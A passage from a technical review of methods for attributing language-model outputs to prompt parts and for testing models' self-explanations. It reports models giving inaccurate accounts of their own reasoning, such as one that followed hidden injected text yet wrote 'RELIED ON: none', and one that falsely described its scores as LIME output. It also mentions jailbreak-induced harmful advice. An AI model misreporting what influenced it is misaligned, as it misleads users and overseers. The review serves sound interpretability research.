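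Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, was built to meet these conditions. It learned to restore tokens hidden behind a mask symbol, so the symbol came to stand for missing information. Training draws a separate hiding rate for each block of text, uniformly between 0 and 1. In a block of n tokens, this makes every number of hidden tokens from 0 to n equally likely. The model therefore trains on blocks with three tokens missing as often as on blocks with half of them missing, which a test of joint removals needs.

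The model was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark score came within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Madsen and colleagues also report that their interpretability measures improved as the models grew. Those measures concern some 33,000 labelled concepts inside the model, such as how accurately it predicts them and how much of its output depends on them. They are not evidence that the scores for prompt tokens predict the effect of removing those tokens.

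Steerling-8B scores prompt tokens with integrated gradients, starting from the mask symbol. Madsen and colleagues describe the steps between the mask and the real token as states the model trained on, but they also say that each token was either hidden or visible during training. The model therefore trained on the two ends of the path but not on the blends between them. The formula, as written, also moves one token at a time, so with enough steps its result is the leave-one-out score for masking that token, which a single extra run of the model would give exactly. Training with masks makes this kind of removal less unusual for the model, but leave-one-out still works poorly when units are redundant.

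The validity condition also can't be taken literally, because it would then exclude even the unaltered prompt. Each block draws its own hiding rate, so this kind of training almost never includes a long text with no gaps. With ten blocks of 32 tokens, the chance that all ten are complete is about one in 1.5 quadrillion. The validity of a removal test depends on how well the model generalises from its training to the edited prompt, which is a matter of degree.

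The mask also has its own meaning. In "from Monday to [mask]", it indicates that an unknown word belongs there, not that there is no word. A removal test on an ordinary chat model still shows how the model responds to the edited prompt. Whether the model was trained on prompts edited in this way matters for the further claim that the missing content caused the response.

### How the choice of similarity measure changes the result

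Researchers who generate new replies must decide how to compare them with the old one. The sentence-attribution study did this in three ways, using biographies that a model had written from lists of facts. For each explanation, it measured how much of a target sentence survived when the prompt contained only the selected facts, and how much survived when the prompt contained everything else. It reports the difference:

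gap(S) = retention with S alone − retention without S

The entailment measure uses a classifier to judge whether the new text implies or contradicts the target sentence. Cosine similarity compares the target sentence's meaning with that of the closest sentence in the new text. The third measure is the log-probability of the target sentence, rescaled so that the full prompt scores 1 and an empty prompt scores 0. The table shows the gaps for biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B, and larger gaps are better.

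| How the facts were selected | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words with the target | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, using text outputs only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| The study's trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Scores from Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

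Word matching is the best method by a wide margin on log-probability but second to last in this table on entailment. Llama's own scores are slightly better than word matching on entailment but nearly as bad as random selection on log-probability. The contrast is even sharper on Gemma-2-9B, where Gemma's own scores have the best entailment gap of the eight methods compared, at 0.289, but a cosine gap of −0.065.

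The study treats entailment as the gold standard, which has the advantage of tolerating paraphrase. But its version ignores the verdict "neutral" and compares only "implies" with "contradicts", so a text on another subject, which does neither, may get an almost arbitrary score. The results for two attention-based methods on Gemma suggest that this matters. Attention weights are normally above zero, and the study kept every sentence with a positive score, so these methods probably selected the whole prompt, and removing their selection left nothing. The replies to what remained still scored about 0.86 out of 1 for retaining the target. On the log-probability scale, an empty prompt scores 0 by definition.

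The gap also depends on the size of the selection. Selecting the whole prompt gives a log-probability gap of 1, the highest possible score, although it explains nothing. Selecting a few random sentences tends to give a negative gap, because removing them leaves nearly all of the prompt. A fair comparison would have every method select the same number of sentences.

The results for the two target models are also less independent than they should be. For four of the eight methods, the sufficiency score under entailment is exactly 0.180 higher on Gemma than on Llama, and the comprehensiveness score is exactly 0.060 higher. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce the same differences, to three decimal places, for four methods, so the Gemma results shouldn't count as a replication until the match is explained.

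Sun concludes that no single evaluation metric is sufficient across all tasks. The measure used to test a prompt explanation should depend on what the explanation claims. Log-probability suits a claim about why the model used a particular phrase, but a claim about why it stated a fact needs a measure of whether the output states that fact.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had made so many comparisons, without correcting for the number, that some showed a signal by chance.

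*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that several methods for explaining neural networks return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In 2018, for instance, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that the regions of an image highlighted as important could still look sensible.

The paper's own experiments use probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on BERT, an early language model, distinguished positive from negative film reviews well above chance at every layer. But the researchers also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the probes on the trained model were not significantly better than these at any layer. Random guessing was too weak a baseline, because a network can pass on information from the words of a review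 without having learned anything about sentiment.

The proposed test compares the result for the trained model with the results for B randomised ones:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to get below the usual 5% threshold.

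Running the same removal test on a random network can show whether an explanation reflects learned behaviour. If the last few words of the prompt also receive most of the credit in random networks, a similar ranking from the trained model may reflect only its architecture. The leave-one-out scores for a random network are still correct. If removing a word changes the network's output, the word influenced that output, even though the network has learned nothing.

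The paper also suggests controls that keep the trained model and shuffle its inputs or labels. For prompts, this could mean pairing each prompt with a reply to a different prompt and running the whole search on the mismatched pair. Any set of words the search finds there cannot have led to the reply. If the mismatched pairs produce drops as large as the real ones, the search is probably finding odd deletions, as in the example with 4,950 pairs.

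The wider proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. They would then report how much error remains, how uncertain the estimate is and whether other explanations fit equally well.

The paper illustrates the last point with a network that outputs 1 if either of two internal parts is on, where both parts copy the input. Keeping either part alone reproduces the output, so that test does not show whether the network uses one part or both. Forcing either part on while the input is off changes the output, which shows that the network uses both. Answering the question required a different intervention, not more data of the same kind. Similarly, changing the date in one email can reveal an influence that deleting the email does not.

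### What the impossibility theorem proves

Many methods summarise a model's behaviour by giving each feature a score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of these scores can be useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the average output for a baseline, such as an empty or typical input.
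- Linearity: if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Shapley values, in their common form known as SHAP, have both properties, and so do integrated gradients under mild conditions.

Suppose a model f has a single feature, with a value of 5 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at f(5) − f(0). If three models all output 10 at both points, the feature's score is 0 in all three. Yet near 5, the output could rise with the feature in one model, fall in another and stay flat in the third. The score therefore cannot show whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

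The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any two ways the output might respond to a feature near its actual value, there are two models that respond in those ways and give the feature the same score. In the worst case, a rule that uses only the score to decide between the two can do no better than guessing. For example, if a rule detects models whose output rises with the feature at least 80% of the time, there are models whose output falls that it wrongly calls rising at least 80% of the time. The same holds for groups of features, so combining several individual scores does not help.

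The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to contain the counterexamples. For a single feature, the counterexamples need only two straight pieces outside the neighbourhood, which neural networks can easily represent. The theorem covers the worst case, and training might produce better-behaved models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the tests used language models.

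### Which prompt methods the theorem covers

Prompt methods that keep or remove whole units do not meet the continuity assumption, because each unit is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, which does not clearly include features with two. For a prompt with one unit, the Shapley value is exactly the effect of removing that unit.

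With two units, interactions cause the same problem. The emails, the price and the quantity all have a Shapley value of 15, although removing one email causes a drop of 2 and removing the price causes a drop of 29. Shapley values therefore don't determine the effect of removing a unit, even where the published proof does not apply.

| Method | Are its scores complete and linear? |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | Yes, but keep-or-remove masks fall outside the proof |
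| Integrated gradients | Yes, and token embeddings can vary continuously |
| Leave-one-out | Not complete, since the scores need not add up to the total effect |
| LIME and ContextCite | Not complete, since they fit weights to the data |
| TracLLM | Not complete, since it averages only the largest effects |
| Möbius interactions | They score sets as well as single units |
| JoPA, BLIP and CELL | They return a set or an edited prompt, with no score for each unit |

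A method outside the theorem can still mislead, as leave-one-out does with redundant units.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can succeed. This is encouraging for prompts with redundant or synergistic units, provided that the method finds the right groups. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is more notable than *Sum-of-Parts* suggests, because its counterexamples are so simple. The paper calls that theorem unsurprising because a linear summary obviously cannot capture a model with many linear pieces.

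*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings that are meant to hold for more than one model. Suppose two models perform equally well, but one relies more on "beach" and the other on "sea". No single ranking can match both models and still place one word above the other. The paper includes a computer-checked proof. The result does not apply to an explanation of one fixed model, but a vendor's next update may rely on the other word, even if the replies look the same.

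### Testing a specific edit directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also show a way around their theorem, which limits what anyone can infer from a summary score. To learn whether a change to the input would alter the output, an experimenter can make the change and run the model, without using a summary score.

They work out how many runs this takes when the experimenter knows only a range of possible changes. The method tries random values in the range and checks whether any of them alters the output. It needs a limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise a sudden jump could hide between the values tested. If a relevant change shows up in at least a fraction r of the range for each of p features, the chance of finding it in n runs is

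1 − (1 − rᵖ)ⁿ

With r = 0.4, five runs give a 92% chance of changing a given feature at least once. If ten features must change together, it takes about 22,000 runs to have a 90% chance of that happening at least once. Direct testing therefore needs few runs to answer a specific question but very many to answer an open-ended one.

The most specific question to ask about a prompt is what happens under one particular edit. Scoring the original reply under the edited prompt takes one run, while comparing a trait across freshly sampled replies may take a few hundred. But the result covers only that edit. Deleting both delivery emails shows what happens without them, and finding out what happens if both say Thursday requires another test. A long prompt has too many possible edits to test them all, so attribution scores and searches are still useful for choosing a few to test.

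## Checking what models say influenced them

Asking the model what mattered takes the least computation of any way to choose which edits to test. It needs only one run, however long the prompt is, and the reply can name several prompt units together. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no extra information about how it reached that answer. The explanation may therefore give a good reason for the answer even if that reason played no part in causing it.

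Experimenters can check such reports by editing the prompt. If a model writes that it relied on an email, they can remove the email and see whether the answer changes. The same position paper argues that existing faithfulness tests may not suit self-explanations, partly because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Running each prompt several times addresses part of this objection.

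### How CREDIT labels influence

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used repeated removal to test and train models in *Did the Model Use That?*, with a method called CREDIT. They give a model a trivia question and a piece of information that points to some answer X, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably X. The model answers and adds a line beginning "RELIED ON:", which names the information its answer depends on or reads "none". The model also answers four times without the information. If the original answer was X, the number of those four answers that are also X determines whether the original is labeled as relying on the information.

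| Answers of X without the information | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Influential |
| 2 | No label |
| 3 or 4 | Non-influential |

If the original answer was not X, the information counts as non-influential, even if it changed the answer in some other way.

Four runs are enough to judge clear cases but not close ones. If a model would answer X half the time without the information, the rule is equally likely to label it influential or non-influential (31% each). Such cases seem uncommon, since only 1% to 6% of user suggestions were left unlabeled.

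The "RELIED ON" line can leave out influential information (an omission) or credit information that made no difference (a false attribution). Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential cases that the line credits and the share of non-influential cases that it doesn't. A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50, as does a model that credits everything.

Eleven commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. Nine of them credited at most 31% of the suggestions that influenced them, including Claude Opus 5.5 (10%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (17%). GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the others, so its reports are little help in identifying which ones mattered. GPT-5.5 scored highest, crediting 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

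### Training the last line

CREDIT fine-tunes a model on its own replies and needs no human labels. The model answers questions that come with user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs or another AI's answers. Software computes whether this added information influenced each answer and rewrites only the last line of the reply to match. If it did, the new line names the source and adds that the model would not have given this answer without that information.

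The table shows the results for user suggestions with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Told to name only information that changed the answer | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
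| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

Shuffling the labels removes the gain, so it comes from the labels and not from practice at writing the line. The model trained on its reasoning acknowledged influence in that reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but not in the line that the user reads. Three other open models improved from 0.60–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

A much simpler rule, which credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, does almost as well. It scores 0.76 to 0.89 because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, so this rule scores 0.50 by construction. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score on this test from 0.49 to 0.77, so the model learned more than to check for agreement, though less than the headline figure suggests.

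Across six kinds of information, the trained model was wrong in 24% of cases where it credited the information and 13% of cases where it wrote "none". In one example, the question was which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, and hidden text in the prompt gave Fidel Castro as the verified answer. The model answered Trotsky all four times without that text. When the text was included, it answered Castro, named the hidden text in its reasoning, and then wrote "RELIED ON: none".

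Accuracy on hidden text of this kind rose from 0.51 to 0.75, even though the training did not include it. Accuracy on notes in the system prompt, also absent from training, barely changed (0.62 to 0.63). Training on user suggestions alone made other reports worse, with accuracy on tool outputs falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

Rerunning the question once without the suggestion reproduces the four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. Zhou and colleagues call this estimate optimistic because the rerun was one of the four runs used for the labels. Even so, anyone who can rerun the model should trust the rerun over the trained model's statement. The statement is more useful to someone who has only one reply and cannot rerun the model.

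### Conflicting and redundant pieces

The researchers also put two conflicting pieces in one prompt, such as a user's suggestion and a tool output, where one gave the correct answer and the other a wrong one. They removed each piece in turn and left the other in place. CREDIT raised balanced accuracy on three models from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79, although it had trained them only on single pieces. With three pieces, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.74 to 0.86, but the larger Qwen3-14B improved only from 0.78 to 0.79.

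The simple rule of crediting whichever of the two pieces the answer agreed with scored between 0.82 and 0.96 here, and beat CREDIT on all three models. CREDIT did better only among pieces whose answer the model gave, where it scored 0.69 to 0.74 and the rule was again at chance.

When parts of a prompt conflict, labeling one of them influential also means something different. Suppose a model can answer a question correctly on its own, a tool output confirms that answer, and a user suggests a different one. If the model switches to the user's answer when the tool output is removed, the tool output counts as influential, even though the model would have given the same correct answer without either the tool output or the user's suggestion.

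Two conflicting pieces cannot be redundant, so these prompts avoid the case where removing one piece at a time gives the wrong label. With the two redundant delivery emails, all four answers remain "Tuesday" whichever email the experimenter removes, so the rule labels both non-influential. The target line becomes "RELIED ON: none", which the instruction defines as answering only from the model's own knowledge, but the model could not have known the date without the emails. Training on many such labels would teach a model to leave out sources it relied on.

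Synergy causes a different problem because the rule covers only information that states or argues for an answer, and neither a price nor a quantity alone states the total. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that pieces which matter only jointly must be removed in combination. Testing every combination of ten pieces four times would take 4,092 runs, compared with 40 for single removals, but removing all ten together would add only four. If that changes the answer when no single removal did, the label "none" is wrong and the responsible group is worth searching for.

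### Other ways to train self-explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, also derived training labels from ablation. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a redaction marker and selected the word with the highest leave-one-out score. They trained Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2, to name that word, redact it, or replace it so that the label would change. An explanation passes if the corresponding edit reverses the prediction.

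Training the 7-billion-parameter version to name the word raised its pass rate from 12% to 30% for the sentiment of short social media posts. The 13-billion version improved from 30% to 60% at replacing words, but fell from 24% to 19% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Training on single words also helped when the model could name several, raising the smaller version's pass rate from 22% to 45%.

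The training labels had a pass rate of only 34% for the smaller version. With just two possible predictions, removing the most influential word reverses the prediction if removing any single word does. So in about two thirds of the posts, no single removal was enough, but the model still learned to name one word. The trained model's 30% is close to the most that single words can achieve, so further progress would need training labels that name sets of words.

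In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used a reward instead of fixed target explanations. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must say why. If inserting "secretly" changes the model's answer from being helpful to taking credit, the model earns a reward for mentioning the word in its explanation. If the answer stays the same, it earns the reward for leaving the word out.

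Training raised the correlation between influence and mention for inserted words from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If both kinds of error are equally common, 0.54 means the model is right about 77% of the time. Llama's skill carried over weakly to users' opinions (0.18), but Qwen's did not carry over. The influence labels came from the models before training, so Cheah and colleagues warn that some of the gain may come from the models' answers drifting towards the old labels. The paper also reports strong results for training on users' opinions, but those scores (0.664 and 0.607) are identical to its scores for a separate yes-or-no test, so they need checking.

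### Counterfactuals that models write

A model can also propose an edit that would change its answer. It writes one edit without trying it, whereas CELL tests its edits on the model as it searches. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, the model labels a text, rewrites the text as little as possible to reverse the label, and then labels the new version.

The study compares three prompts for the second stage. The plain prompt gives the text and the target label. Another keeps the first two stages in one conversation, and the third asks the model to list the decisive words before editing them. The table shows how often the label flipped.

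| Task and model | Plain prompt | Same conversation | Words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama 1B | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Film reviews, Llama 70B | 82% | 96% | 89% |
| Film reviews, Qwen 72B | 94% | 85% | 83% |
| Sentence inference, Llama 1B | 22% | 26% | 11% |
| Sentence inference, Llama 70B | 87% | 91% | 87% |
| Sentence inference, Qwen 72B | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Average of ten models on both tasks | 62% | 65% | 63% |

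Model size matters much more than the prompt, and each doubling added about 12 percentage points. The study's conclusion that listing words first lowers faithfulness holds in comparison with the shared conversation but not with the plain prompt, which had the lower flip rate in 11 of the 20 settings.

Larger models may simply be better at editing. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would reverse almost any classifier's label, and a model can make that edit without any self-knowledge. To test this, researchers could give the small models edits written by the large ones. If those edits flip the small models' labels much more often than the small models' own edits do, the flip rate mostly measures skill at editing.

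Models find it harder to edit an input so that their own prediction changes when the edit must be as small as possible. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on cases with only two to four features, so they could check every possible change. When the edit could be any size, the models' edits nearly always reversed their predictions but were larger than necessary. To make a house worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 raised every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, and their average success rate on income predictions fell from 97% to 36%. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, likewise found that models' predictions often disagree with their own counterfactual reasoning.

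### Using self-reports to narrow a search

Models' explanations of their own answers carry some information about their behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had other models predict how each of 18 models would answer a slightly different case, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, and they helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of the models' own explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This supports using a self-report to suggest which parts of the prompt to remove, and an ablation to confirm whether those parts influenced the output.

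In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) built a method on this idea. In entity resolution, a model decides whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. The researchers tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Each model scored the importance of the fields or words in the records and proposed a change that would reverse its decision.

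The explanations depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. The rank correlation between importance scores from three different prompting styles was often below 0.5 for Claude and Llama and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The changes to fields that the models proposed reversed the decision 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for methods that search by altering the records. One of those methods, CERTA, always succeeded because it keeps altering a record until the decision flips.

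The models' accounts of their own methods were also unreliable. ChatGPT-5's responses usually described its scores as the output of LIME, which requires running a model many times on altered inputs, although it had produced them in a single reply. Some responses called the numbers placeholders.

The researchers' hybrid method, Ellmer, collects importance scores with all three prompts and keeps the features that appear most often among the top-ranked ones, adding more if their combined score is too low. A search method such as CERTA then alters only those features. Ellmer's importance rankings did almost as well as CERTA's in removal tests, and its proposed changes also reversed every decision. According to the results section, Ellmer used 10 to 100 times fewer tokens than the full search methods, but the abstract gives a saving of up to tenfold.

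A short list also makes it practical to test parts of the prompt jointly. Ellmer starts with five words, which have only 31 possible combinations, so software could test the removal of each combination. But if the model lists only one of two redundant units, a search limited to its list will miss the pair. A sensible first test is to remove everything on the list at once. If the answer stays the same, the search needs to include parts of the prompt that the model did not list.

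## Causes that the prompt alone does not show

A search can correctly identify the words in a prompt that caused an answer and still explain the answer incompletely. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they predict each step from the prompt and the steps already written. A sentence in the prompt may directly affect only the first step, which then affects everything after it.

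### Fixed reasoning and fresh reasoning

Suppose a prompt states that tickets cost £20 each, that Ana is buying four and that each order carries a £5 booking fee. Asked what Ana will pay, the model writes three steps:

1. Four tickets at £20 cost £80.
2. The booking fee brings the total to £85.
3. Ana pays £85.

To explain the third step, an experimenter can edit the prompt, leave the first two steps as they are, and record the log-probability of "Ana pays £85". Or they can let the model reason again from the edited prompt and count how often it reaches £85.

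| Edit to the prompt (invented) | Log-probability of step 3, steps 1 and 2 fixed | Replies giving £85 out of 100, fresh reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | 97 |
| Remove the price | −0.2 | 0 |
| Remove the fee | −0.2 | 2 |
| Change the price to £30 | −0.4 | 1 |

With the reasoning fixed, the price looks irrelevant because the model can copy £85 from step 2. That is correct if the question is only whether the price affects the answer other than through the written steps. But most people who ask why the model answered £85 want the total effect, which can be measured only if the model writes its reasoning again.

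Scoring the reasoning and the answer together, as JoPA does, recovers part of the effect. Removing the price makes "£20" in step 1 much less probable, which lowers the score of the whole output. But the score would fall in the same way if the price appeared in the reasoning but had no effect on the answer.

This problem would be common under a hypothesis from *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) that when a model reads finished reasoning, its answer mostly follows the answer stated there and depends less on the intermediate steps. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically settle on an answer well before the reasoning ends, often in a single step. Later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. An experimenter who holds the reasoning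 fixed beyond that point may find that the prompt has almost no influence, even if it determined the answer earlier.

If the model reasons afresh after each edit, its replies vary randomly, so each edit needs many replies. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires this kind of resampling. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) instead studies one specific piece of reasoning, which only requires scoring existing text. Its method, AttriCoT, removes each prompt unit and each reasoning step in turn and records how the log-probability of every later step changes. With 10 prompt units and 40 steps, 50 such runs cover every pairing of a removed part with a later step.

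In tests by Wei and colleagues on maths, logic and knowledge questions, prompt units mattered most relative to earlier steps at the start of the reasoning. Their relative importance then fell, and generally rose again in the middle or later part. The researchers suggest, but have not yet confirmed, that models return to the question to check an answer they have reached.

### How CAGE follows influence back to the prompt

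Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, estimate indirect influence without generating new reasoning. Their method, CAGE, came out in December 2025 and works in three stages:

1. An existing attribution method scores how strongly each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether in the prompt or in the reply.
2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the scores for each generated sentence by their total, which turns them into weights that add up to 1.
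3. It multiplies the weights along every path from the explained sentence back to the prompt, then adds up the paths that end at the same prompt sentence.

In the ticket example, the weights might look like this:

| Generated sentence (invented) | Price | Quantity | Fee | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| Step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

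The price reaches step 3 only through both earlier steps, so its share is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. The quantity gets the same 0.27 plus its direct weight of 0.1, or 0.37, and the fee gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The shares add up to 1. Direct attribution uses only the prompt columns in the last row, so it would give all the credit to the quantity, perhaps because the sentence stating the quantity names Ana.

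If A is the table of weights written as a square matrix, the sums over all paths are

A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct influence, A² covers paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The paper also prints a formula for a single output, but as written it stops at A² and would give the price no credit here.

Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because multiplying them along a path flips signs and makes effects cancel. As a result, CAGE cannot show that a sentence made a step less likely. Normalising the scores also hides their size. The weights for a sentence add up to 1 whether its largest raw score was 6 or 0.06, so CAGE traces a step entirely to the prompt even if the model relied mostly on its training to write it. The shares also don't show joint effects. Shares of 0.27, 0.37 and 0.36 look like three partial contributions, although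 removing any one of the three sentences changes the answer.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the sign and the size. It masks all the prompt tokens under study, measures the change in the log-probability of the stored reply, and divides exactly that change among the tokens. If that change is small, the scores add up to almost zero, though large positive and negative scores can still cancel. When two quantities inside the model change together, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them, so its scores do not reveal interactions either.

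### How much CAGE improves on direct attribution

Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five existing attribution methods and compared each combination with the same method applied directly. They used deletion tests, which replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-ranked sentences. The CAGE versions did better in all 80 of these comparisons in the main results.

The average gain was 11% for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B on questions that require several facts and on a task of listing facts from the prompt. It was 16% on arithmetic word problems, across four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The gain depended heavily on the underlying method. In the first set of tests, it averaged about 18% for leave-one-out scores, but only about 4% for a method that makes the same replacements and measures how much the model's predictions shift over its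 whole vocabulary.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, average gains of up to 40%, from another test. For that test, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into the arithmetic problems and checked how many of the necessary sentences received roughly equal credit. CAGE's best score was 0.635 out of 1, so even then it gave more than a third of the necessary sentences too much or too little credit.

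The deletion tests score the original text without letting the model reason again. They therefore support CAGE's account of one existing reply, but do not show that deleting the top-ranked sentences would change the answer if the model reasoned again. The main tests of DeltaTrace have the same limit. In one deletion test on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 of 13 tasks against six other methods, which did not include CAGE.

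*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that, in models that process images and text, methods which trace an output back only a few steps give too much credit to intermediate reasoning and too little to the evidence behind it.

The chains are even longer when a model acts as an agent over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The promise depends on an earlier turn, in which the assistant judged the customer eligible by combining the customer's health reason with an insurance record from a tool. Direct attribution gave its highest score to a tool result that confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance.

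Tokengeist attributes the promise to earlier turns, then does the same for those turns until it reaches text from outside the model. With the two strongest attention-based scoring methods, this raised the share of original sources found in one set of conversations from 18% to 87%. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked a sample. GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's side of these conversations, but other models did the attributing. The 87% is therefore evidence that Tokengeist finds where the information came from, but not that it finds what caused GPT-4.1 to use it.

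### What internal features add to ablation

These edits to the text do not show how the model turned a prompt into a reply. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that JoPA does not explain this mechanism. To study it, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features match recognisable concepts, such as poetry or arithmetic.

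Ordinary sparse autoencoders describe each token separately, which produces far too many features to read in a long conversation. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) first average the activity over a whole turn or paragraph. Each turn or paragraph then has about 128 active features, regardless of length.

They tested the approach on Qwen-2.5-7B with an invented system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. It had twelve paragraphs, each with its own instruction, and each of eight user questions targeted one paragraph. The researchers estimated how strongly features from each paragraph influenced the output, through other features in four layers of the model. They then compared the targeted paragraph's share of the influence with its share under a neutral request. Five of the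 eight results were:

| User's question | Targeted instruction | Share, neutral request | Share, this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's name and maker | State its identity | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| A message about feeling hopeless | Give a crisis line number | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 347 multiplied by 28 | Show the working | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| A sonnet about the sea | Offer a haiku | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Fish near coral reefs | Give expert detail on marine biology | 13.8% | 14.1% |

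The share rose in all eight cases, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. If each share were equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would rise only once in 256 tries, so the increase is probably not due to chance. Even when the user wrote about feeling hopeless, the crisis line paragraph stayed below 8.3%, the share each of the twelve paragraphs would get from an equal division, so someone who ranked paragraphs by share would miss it. The comparison also covers only the targeted paragraph, so another paragraph may have risen more.

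The researchers did not remove any paragraphs in this case study. Removing the instruction would show more directly whether the model still gives the crisis line number without it. The features suggest a possible route from the prompt to the output. In a conversation where the model produced repetitive nonsense, Der and colleagues traced the output to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. They assembled this chain by hand from a much larger graph, and a language model had written the feature labels, so the chain is a hypothesis to test.

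To test the predicted links between features, the researchers left the prompt unchanged, strengthened one feature at a time and measured the effect on another. They made 36,000 of these interventions across 300 conversations, using three kinds of autoencoder. The effect nearly always had the predicted direction, but its size was harder to predict, especially in longer conversations. The researchers tested the strongest links between features, but they did not test whether a whole chain from a paragraph of the prompt to the answer is right.

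Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ADAG* that earlier work of this kind relied on people's ad hoc judgements about what each feature does. Their system groups and describes features automatically. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found groups that were responsible for harmful advice after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training). Researchers can also use these groups to steer the model.

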